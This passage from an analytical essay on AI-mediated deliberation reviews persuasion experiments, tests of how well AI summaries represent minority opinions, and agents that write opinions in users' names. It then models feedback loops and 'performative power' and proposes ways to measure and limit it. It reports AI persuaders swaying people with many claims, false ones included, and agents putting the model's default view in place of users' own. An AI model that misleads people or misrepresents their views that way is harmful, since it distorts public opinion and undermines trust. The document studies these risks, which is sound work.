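An AI that argues for one side should move people further than one that looks for common ground. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far one-sided AIs move people in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

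The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points relative to the control group, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After eight more hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, the debaters raised agreement by 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been chance.

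Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Participants' critiques may therefore be a poor safeguard against false statements in a mediator's draft.

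A rise of 13 points is 26% of the distance to full agreement if the average participant began at 50, 19% if they began at 30, and 33% if they began at 60. In the small model, with ε at 0.25 and a training weight of 0.9, the tilt has 13% of the weight in the stable drafts, and the public that began at 0.40 ratifies 0.41. On these figures, a loop with drafts as influential as the best AI persuaders would still return most of the way to the public's opinion if nothing carried over.

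A mediator will probably influence people less than this, mainly because it is not trying to win them over. It is instructed to be neutral, so it does not choose facts to support one conclusion, and it builds its draft from the participants' own opinions. It also gives them only a page or so to read, instead of a quarter of an hour of argument. Brevity alone would not make it harmless, since the AI that wrote only 55 words at a time still moved people by nearly ten points.

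Even so, the figure for group statements could be higher than 0.25, because a person reads a group statement as a summary of what she and others think, whereas in an argument she knows that someone is trying to change her mind. Labelling the statement as AI-generated would not necessarily put her on guard. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier work found messages with such labels to be no less persuasive.

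The effect of AI drafts on the approved text is more uncertain than their effect on opinions. Participants in the Habermas Machine sessions chose among statements that the machine had written, so the approved wording was the machine's even when nobody's opinion had moved. This does little harm if the machine represents their opinions well, but if it doesn't, the approved statement could be much closer to the machine's position than any survey of attitudes would suggest. Persuasion experiments cannot measure this part of ε.

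### What remained after ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants to answer again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments did so, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

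Their fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, three times as much as a conversation with a professional fundraiser did. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and detected no effect of either conversation.

The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and many participants did not return, though the AI's advantage over humans in the policy experiments held after correcting for the dropout. Earlier studies had followed people for only one or two months. In one, published in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Perhaps people who have seen evidence against a belief about what happened are less likely to return to it than to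 an earlier opinion about policy. If so, carry-over would be higher for the factual parts of a public question than for the values at stake.

The policy result implies a carry-over of about 0.14 over ten months, with a range of 0.03 to 0.26 based on the confidence interval for the later effect. If ε is 0.25, δ is 0.14, the training weight is 0.9 and the public deliberates once every ten months, the public's distance from the tilt in the small model halves about every 160 rounds, or more than 130 years. The public would drift towards the tilt too slowly for anyone to notice, and other influences on opinion would be far larger.

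More frequent sessions could change this conclusion. The model treats whatever carries over as permanent, but suppose instead that opinion keeps returning to x* between sessions. Let r be the share of people's displacement from x* that survives until the next session, and let S be the gap between x* and a draft that stays in the same place. If people are displaced by D before a session, they are displaced by (1 − ε)D + εS after it, and by r times that amount when the next one begins. The displacement stops changing when

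D = rεS/[1 − r(1 − ε)]

With x* = 0.40, drafts at 0.80 and ε = 0.25, sessions every ten months (r = 0.14) would hold people's opinion at about 0.42. If the effect fades at a steady rate, 82% survives a month, and monthly sessions would hold opinion at 0.61. If most of the fading happens early, so that only 40% survives the first month, monthly sessions would hold it at 0.46. These calculations assume that a tenth session moves people as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and Williams-Ceci's experiments did not test this for writing assistants either.

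### Whose opinions reach the summary

Before a draft can influence anyone, the mediator has to represent what people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models do this. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had the models summarise them in batches of 10 to 300.

To score the summaries, the team recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it, among other qualities. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which compared each summary with each opinion. The best models averaged about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst averaged 0.55. Larger batches improved the average score only up to about 100 opinions.

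To study minority views, the researchers asked 1,000 new people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. People who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' scored lower on representation with every model. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used text embeddings to find opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

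A lower score for a rare argument isn't necessarily unfair, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most unusual points. The result for people who felt they were in a minority is more troubling, because many of them held fairly common opinions but expressed them hesitantly. Of the people who felt they were in a minority or made an unusual argument, fewer than a tenth were in both groups. A mediator that overlooks hesitant people will misreport public opinion whenever hesitation is more common on one side.

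The judge model is a weak point in this evidence. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, though general-purpose language models did much worse. It may also underrate summaries when it compares them with oddly worded opinions. The setting also differs from the Habermas Machine's, because the models wrote one summary of up to 1,000 opinions and nobody could object to it. The Habermas Machine worked with groups of five, and its statements gave minorities extra weight after the critiques. The two findings are compatible if the critiques are what gives minorities the extra weight, in which case a large consultation without critiques loses that safeguard.

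*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for using AI in this way but lists the under-representation of minority views as a problem to solve. One alternative is to publish a selection of participants' own statements. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared ways to make this selection in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, using data from the platform Remesh.

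One of the standards Hafid and colleagues used is justified representation. When k statements are selected to represent n people, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves a selected statement. With 100 people and five selected statements, this applies to any group of at least 20 who agree on a statement, but it guarantees only one of them a selected statement they approve. A stricter version assigns participants evenly among the selected statements, so a few popular statements cannot count as representing everyone. No method was best on every measure, but a rule combining the stricter standard with a penalty for repetition gave the best balance of diversity and proportional representation when choosing up to about five statements. Because these methods select statements that participants wrote, they cannot misquote anyone or produce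 a compromise that no participant has written.

### When an agent writes the participant's opinion

So far, the participant's own opinion has been the only input the mediator did not write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where an AI agent writes that opinion too. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join deliberations while she is away, write an opinion in her name, propose group statements and rank those of other agents. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

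Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as uniform (0.747), and longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

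The pattern suggests that agents fill gaps in their knowledge of a user with the model's usual answer. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed an interview may already have held more varied views. The study did not compare the agents' opinions with what the users would have written. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, came closer by having GPT-4.1 predict 90 interviewees' positions on two policies from their interviews. On average, the predictions matched the positions people had given beforehand 82% of the time. This was an easy test because the interviewer had asked about both policies.

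Habermolt users can correct their agents, and a weekly email invites them to, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site's records don't distinguish satisfaction from inattention. The records also don't show whether a user revised an opinion because the agent had been wrong (a reporting error) or because she had changed her mind (carry-over). Confusing the two would make any estimate of δ from these records unreliable.

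The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method produced the statements that seemed to represent the agents best, but they were vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practical detail. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, though one judge found its statements much less representative. The users did not rate the statements. Both judges worked from the agents' notes and opinions, so a high score means that a statement suited the agents.

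Delegation changes the inputs to the small model. If agents write opinions that are 70% the user's (0.40) and 30% the AI model's default answer (0.80), the average input is 0.52. The loop then returns to 0.52 instead of 0.40, even if the mediator has no tilt, the developer trains only on ratified statements, and nothing carries over. The 30% is invented, and Habermolt's data cannot supply the real figure. Some participants in an ordinary deliberation will probably also submit opinions that a model helped to write, since hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026).

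### The loop, link by link

One experiment tested nearly the whole feedback loop, though with judgements of faces instead of opinions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an algorithm trained on people's slightly biased judgements of whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. New participants gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's, and could then change theirs. When the two differed, they switched 33% of the time, which on average amounts to ε = 0.33. Working with the biased algorithm also increased their own bias. The experiment shows that a bias can pass from one group of people to another through a trained model. But the 33% figure is a poor guide to ε in politics, because people may defer to a machine more readily about a quick visual impression than about a road through their town.

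The table places each study on the part of the loop that it tests.

| Study | Link | Result | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues | User to agent's written opinion | Less varied without a topic interview; 8 of 91 users ever revised one | No measure of users' views |
| Ravi and colleagues | Interview to predicted position | 82% average accuracy | Positions given before the interview |
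| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Opinions to summary | Minority views scored up to 0.08 lower | No measure of later views |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Original text to edited text | Bias on nearly all topics | No measure of writers' views |
| Jakesch and colleagues, in AIhub | Suggestions to text and stated opinion | Twice as likely to write in agreement | Straight after writing |
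| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in Dolan | Suggestions to stated opinion | Nearly half a point out of five; warnings did not help | Straight after writing |
| Habermas Machine sessions | Draft to approved statement and stated opinion | Groups less divided; no detected effect of biased statements | Straight after the session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argument to stated and later opinion | 12.9 points, falling to 1.9 | 5 to 10 months |
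| *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* | Judgements to trained algorithm to new people | Bias increased | During the same experiment |

None of these studies randomly assigned groups to mediators with different leanings and compared the statements the groups approved, which would measure ε for the text that enters training. None asked people for their opinions again months after a mediated session, so the only long-term estimate of δ comes from research on one-sided persuasion. None brought the same people back to a mediator after its developer had retrained it on their earlier statements. The first of these experiments would take one session per group, while the last would take years.

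## Measuring and limiting a mediator's power over the public

A mediator that moves people slightly in each session could eventually move a whole public a long way, or it could have almost no lasting effect. Measuring a particular mediator's influence would make it easier to choose between the four views, and limiting that influence would make the choice matter less. Competition authorities face a similar problem with search engines and video platforms, whose owners can change what millions of people click on by changing a ranking. Computer scientists designed a measure called performative power for that problem, and it needs only a few changes to apply to mediators.

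### What performative power measures

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined it as the largest average change in people's data that a firm can cause by changing its model:

P = max over f in F of { average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] }

U is the population and F is the set of models the firm could deploy. Person u's data are z(u) under the current model and would be z_f(u) under model f. dist measures the distance between the two, and E is the expected value. An investigator can estimate P without knowing the firm's goals, its competitors or the boundaries of its market, all of which are hard to establish for online platforms.

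The result depends on which actions F contains. In the small model with a draft influence of 0.8 and a training weight of 0.9, the drafts settle at 0.543. A developer who could then replace the next draft with any position from 0 to 1 could move the next ratified statement by up to 0.43, while one who could change only the tilt could move it by at most 0.06.

Low power limits what a firm can gain from steering. As before, L is the steepest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. Compare a model that the firm retrains on existing data with the performatively optimal one:

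PR(retrained) ≤ PR(optimal) + 4LP

The proof relies on every model's data lying within P of the current data, which means the data from any two models are at most 2P apart. The retrained model's loss after deployment is therefore at most 2LP above its loss on the old data. On the old data, it does at least as well as the optimal model. The optimal model's loss on the old data is in turn at most 2LP above its loss after its own deployment. So once deployed, the retrained model's loss is at most 4LP above the optimal model's.

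If P is close to zero, the firm can gain almost nothing from steering, but a large P doesn't imply a large gain. In the small model, with every draft from 0 to 1 allowed, the bound is about 3.5, but steering lowers the loss by only 0.0035.

### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues worked out what gives a firm this power in a model where people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. People will spend no more on changing than the service is worth to them beyond their best alternative. If that surplus is Δ, and c is the largest change that a unit of spending can buy, then

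P ≤ 2cΔ

The factor of 2 allows for people who have already changed as far as they are willing to in one direction and could go equally far in the other. Even a monopoly has no power over people who have an equally good alternative, but a resident who can influence the council only through mediated sessions has none.

A firm has the most power when it can personalise its decisions. Suppose three applicants have scores of 40, 50 and 60, and each would work to gain up to 10 points. A lender that has been accepting everyone introduces a single pass mark of 60. The applicant at 50 gains 10 points, but the one at 40 gives up and the one at 60 has already passed, so the average change is 3.3 points. Individual pass marks of 50, 60 and 70 would lead all three to gain 10. A mediator that wrote a different version of the draft for each participant could likewise have more power than one that wrote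 a single text for everyone.

Competition can reduce power to zero. In the model, two lenders offer the same service, and applicants choose whichever has the lower pass mark. The lenders undercut each other until a lower mark would lose them money. Neither can then change anyone's behaviour, because applicants would respond to a higher mark by going to the other lender. This resembles the classic economic result that two sellers of identical goods compete until neither has any power over the price.

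### An experiment on search rankings

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by moving a result. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures this with a browser extension that rearranges a results page before the user sees it.

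Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used the extension during their ordinary searches. For each query, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made one of several changes, such as swapping two results or hiding advertisements. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice, and repeated searches kept the same arrangement. The researchers discarded each volunteer's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew about the study. After this and other exclusions, 45,625 of the 56,971 clicks remained.

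On Google, the first result received 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when it swapped places with the second, a loss of 44%. Its share fell by 27 percentage points when it swapped with the third. The loss was 66% when the result dropped one place on a page that also had advertisements and shopping boxes, compared with a page that had neither. That figure comes from the 3.2% of clicks on pages where Google would normally show a shopping box.

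Whichever result came first received the most clicks, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings they tested as close to performatively stable. If a search engine learned only from clicks, its data would support any of these orders. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because Google's usual first result received more clicks in first place than other results did there.

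The volunteers were people the researchers had contacted personally. Only about 600 of the queries were on Bing, so the Bing results are much less certain. A click also matters less than an opinion on a public question. But the study shows that outsiders can measure a platform's power without its cooperation.

The researchers also showed how to estimate a platform's power over a wider market. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and a change in ranking removes about 53% of the clicks it gets in those positions. Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's referrals. The same arithmetic applies to a mediator. If a tenth of a town attends mediated sessions and each person's opinion moves by 0.10, the town's average moves by 0.01, not counting any influence on people who did not attend.

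### Comparing mediators on similar groups

For deliberation, the population U can be a set of groups, F the mediators that a developer could deploy, and z the position of the statement that a group ratifies. An organiser randomly assigns comparable groups to the current mediator or an alternative, then compares the average positions of the statements they ratify. The gap between the averages is a lower bound on performative power, because other alternatives might have moved the statements further and because opposite changes cancel out. If the alternative raised half the statements by 0.10 and lowered the rest by 0.10, the averages would be equal even though every statement had moved.

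An outside auditor who cannot alter the mediator could copy the search experiment by showing some groups the mediator's first-choice draft and others its second choice. This would probably understate the developer's power, since both drafts come from the same model.

A test that lasts one round also misses the effect of retraining. Suppose the developer lowers the tilt from 0.80 to 0.30. The next draft falls by (1 − w) × 0.50, or 0.05, and the ratified statement falls by ε times that, or 0.04. But that statement enters the training data and lowers the next draft too, which lowers the next statement, and so on. Each round's additional effect is wε times the one before, so the total is

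1 + wε + (wε)² + … = 1/(1 − wε)

times the effect in the first round. With ε = 0.8 and w = 0.9 this factor is 3.6, and the ratified statements eventually fall by 0.14. The table gives the results for other values of ε, with w still at 0.9.

| Draft influence ε | Effect after one round | Settled effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.143 | 3.6 |
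| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.328 | 6.9 |

If people respond to drafts about as strongly as they do to the best AI persuaders (ε of roughly 0.25), the one-round test misses less than a quarter of the settled effect. The test seriously understates the effect only when people are easily swayed. Carry-over increases the understatement, because the public and the drafts then end at the tilt itself. Lowering the tilt by 0.50 then has a settled effect of 0.50, which is 12.5 times the one-round result at ε = 0.8, although it would take a very long time to appear.

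An organiser can correct for retraining without waiting for it to happen. The test measures how far the drafts differ (0.05) and how far the ratified statements differ (0.04), and dividing the second by the first gives ε. If the developer discloses w, the organiser can then calculate the settled effect from the formula. This assumes that people respond in proportion to the draft, which would not hold for a public prone to bandwagon effects.

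The one-round effect is hard to detect because it is small. Suppose ratified positions vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 at the 5% significance level, an organiser needs about 390 groups per mediator, or nearly 2,000 people in groups of five. A regulator who wanted to keep the settled effect below 0.05 would have to detect a one-round effect of 0.014, which would take about 3,200 groups per mediator. Testing mediators with more extreme tilts would require fewer groups, but would expose participants to drafts the organiser knows are slanted.

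### What records of past sessions can reveal

Experiments are expensive, but developers already hold records of past sessions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an investigator can sometimes estimate performative power from existing data alone. This is difficult with session records because the mediator bases its draft on what the participants wrote, so whenever drafts differ, the groups differ too.

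Suppose a mediator always drafts halfway between a group's opinion x and 0.80, and the records show that groups ratify 0.6x + 0.32. A group that starts at 0.40 reads a draft at 0.60 and ratifies 0.56. People may be moving 80% of the way to the draft, or they may be ignoring it and moving 40% of the way to 0.80 as they think about the issue, because the better arguments are on that side. Both explanations predict the same ratified statement for every group, so more sessions would not help distinguish them. In the small model, only the draft moves people, so a developer could calculate ε from three successive drafts.

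*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that if a person's features completely determine the prediction she receives, data from one deployed model cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features, even when the developer has recorded every prediction. The task is even harder without that record, and the paper notes that standard datasets rarely include it.

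Adding some randomness to the drafts solves the problem. Suppose two groups both start at 0.40, and the mediator randomly shifts each group's draft up or down by 0.05 from 0.60, so that one group reads a draft at 0.55 and the other reads one at 0.65. On average, their ratified statements will differ by 0.08 if people move 80% of the way to the draft, and by zero if people ignore it.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the idea on American census data, adding a simulated reaction to income predictions. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from both the features and the recorded predictions, and then changed the predictor. Without random noise in the predictions, the second model wrongly attributed the whole outcome to them and did worse than a model that ignored them. With even a little noise, it recovered the true effect. But the test used 200,000 records, far more than any deliberation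 has produced, and halving the noise quadruples the sessions needed for the same precision.

Language models usually have some randomness, so the same opinions can lead to different drafts on different runs. A developer who kept all the candidate drafts could use this variation to study how people's reactions depend on the draft. But the results would apply only to drafts that the current mediator might plausibly write, not to those of a mediator with a very different tilt.

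The paper also describes two ways to measure a mediator's influence without randomness. The first uses abrupt changes in the output. If a mediator chooses between two prepared statements, groups just on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike but read different texts, so comparing them reveals the text's effect, at least near the cutoff. The second assumes that the prediction depends on people's features in a more complicated way than their own reactions do, so that an analyst can attribute the complicated part of the outcome to the prediction. This assumption is risky because public opinion can also depend on those features in complicated ways.

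All of these methods assume that one person's draft does not affect anyone else. But participants in a deliberation talk to their neighbours, and people who never meet can influence each other through predictions. An organiser could reduce this problem by assigning mediators to whole towns instead of to individual groups. The estimates would then be less precise, because there are fewer towns than groups.

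A developer might also want to know how uncertain an estimate of the loop's stable point is. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence regions for the model after each retraining, and for the stable point when the convergence condition ε < γ/β holds. The region for the stable point has to be wider because retraining has not finished. In the small model, positions are at most 1 apart, so the extra margin on each side after t retrainings is at most 0.72ᵗ. This bound is 0.37 after three retrainings, which makes the estimate nearly useless, and 0.04 after ten.

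To calculate the regions, the developer must also collect data from slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter. This is practical for a tax rate but not for a language model with billions of parameters. A developer could instead vary a few broad settings, such as the model's tilt on each issue. Li and colleagues tested the method only in simulations with two parameters and a sensitivity of about 0.02, which means people barely react to the model.

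### Power and harm

A high measurement of power is not evidence of harm. Hardt and colleagues treat power as a potential for harm that justifies further investigation, and say that inferring harm from power requires a separate argument. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will be readmitted. Staff give extra care to the patients it flags, and some of them stay well as a result. The hospital uses the model because it has a lot of influence.

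The review describes a dispute between an "appraisal" view, which regards such influence as potentially good, and a "mitigation" view, which aims to counteract it. Donal Khosrowi, the philosopher whose account the review follows, finds neither satisfactory. If developers choose predictions for their good effects, people may stop believing them, but removing every effect would also remove the useful ones. Similarly, a limit on how far a mediator's draft may move people would also restrict drafts that move them with a good argument. It is easier to justify reducing the influence of the tilt, which is the same whatever the participants write.

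### Unmediated and archived opinion

The most direct way to do this is to train the mediator partly on opinions that it has not influenced. Suppose a share q of the deliberation data is unmediated opinion and the rest is ratified statements. The developer then trains on

(1 − q)y + qx* = [1 − (1 − q)ε]x* + (1 − q)εs

This is the same as training only on ratified statements from a public whose draft influence is (1 − q)ε. With ε = 0.8 and q = 0.25, that influence is 0.6, and the tilt's share of the stable draft falls from 36% to 22%. The drafts then settle at 0.49 instead of 0.54, and people ratify 0.47 instead of 0.51. Halving the tilt's weight in training, from 10% to 5%, would have about the same effect. It would require no extra data collection, but the developer may have good reasons for the penalty that produces the tilt, such as keeping the model from imitating abusive text.

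A developer cannot simply add individuals' opinions to the examples that an AI mediator learns to imitate, because those examples are group statements. Statements by human mediators would have the right form, and the mediators' individual leanings would partly cancel out.

People may also write differently if they know their opinions will train the mediator. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a patient who knows that high-risk patients receive extra care might exaggerate her symptoms. Similarly, a resident who is mildly against a road could claim to be strongly against it to pull future drafts further in her direction.

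A more basic problem arises if the effect of earlier drafts carries over. New samples then come from a public that the mediator has already influenced, even if the people sampled have never used it. With a carry-over of 0.1, opinion still ends at the tilt of 0.80 for any q, and new samples only delay this.

An archived sample, which the developer collected before the mediator came into use, does stop the drift. If x₀ is the archived opinion, the drafts and the public both settle at

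[wqx₀ + (1 − w)ν]/[1 − w(1 − q)]

With x₀ = 0.40 and q = 0.25 this is 0.52. As long as the draft influence and the carry-over are both above zero, they affect only how quickly the loop reaches this value, so they do not appear in the formula. The table compares the remedies for several values of q. The last two columns assume a carry-over of 0.1.

| Share q | Tilt's share of draft, no carry-over | Rounds to halve distance to tilt, new samples | Final public opinion, archived sample |
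|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 29 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 45 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 61 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 10% | 93 | 0.44 |

The archive's disadvantage is that it ties the public to its past views. Suppose the loop has settled at 0.52 support for a new road when a flood closes the old one and support rises to 0.70. The archived opinions date from before the flood, so they keep pulling the drafts back toward lower support, and the drafts pull the public with them. In the model, about half the increase disappears within 12 rounds, unless something other than the sessions keeps reminding people of the flood.

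Leaving some towns without a mediator would avoid this. Opinion in those towns would change after a flood but would not follow the drafts, so the developer could use it in place of the archive. The towns would also serve as a comparison group for measuring the mediator's influence. This would work only while they stayed fairly isolated from the rest of the country, and their residents would have to accept a different way of taking part in politics.

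### Rival mediators with the same tilt

Competition is the usual remedy for a firm with too much power, but it may not work for mediators. The result on lenders suggests that two mediators might be enough, but it depends on customers being able to switch whenever they like. A council usually chooses the mediator, so a resident who dislikes the mediator's drafts cannot take her group's deliberation to another company. Even if residents could choose, they might prefer whichever mediator favored their views, which would divide the public instead of protecting it.

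Even successful competition would remove only the part of mediators' effect on the public that comes from steering. Hardt and colleagues also analysed a market in which people spread evenly across many firms that share the same loss. Each firm's power shrinks as the number of firms grows, and the market approaches a performatively stable point. If the firms colluded, or the same investors controlled them, their power would add up and they could choose the performatively optimal point, as a monopoly would. In the small model, the public's prior opinion is 0.40, and people ratify 0.64 with the optimal mediator and 0.51 with the stable one. Perfect competition would therefore remove a little over half of the mediators' effect.

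The rivals' tilts would have to differ to remove the rest. Suppose two mediators each serve half the public and both train on everyone's ratified statements. The average ratified position then depends only on the average of the two tilts. If the tilts are 0.80 and 0.30, people ratify 0.44 on average. Tilts of 0.80 and 0 average 0.40, which matches the public's prior opinion, so the mediators' effects on the average ratified position cancel out. If both tilts are 0.80, people ratify 0.51, as they would with one mediator. The similar biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues found across model families make this last case a realistic concern.

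A shared tilt is also hard to detect by testing companies separately. Suppose ten companies each serve a tenth of the public, and all have a tilt of 0.80. Together they hold the average ratified position 0.114 above the public's prior opinion, but if one company changed its tilt to 0.40, the average would eventually fall by only 0.011. Each company could therefore truthfully say that it had little power over the result.

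To detect this, an organiser would have to compare all the mediators with groups that deliberated without AI. That comparison needs fewer participants than a test of a small change in tilt, because it measures the whole gap. With the same variation between groups as before, about 50 groups on each side would detect a difference of 0.114. But if earlier drafts have already shifted what people think, the groups without AI start from the shifted opinion, and the comparison misses that part of the mediators' influence. To include it, the organiser would need a record of opinion from before the mediators came into general use.
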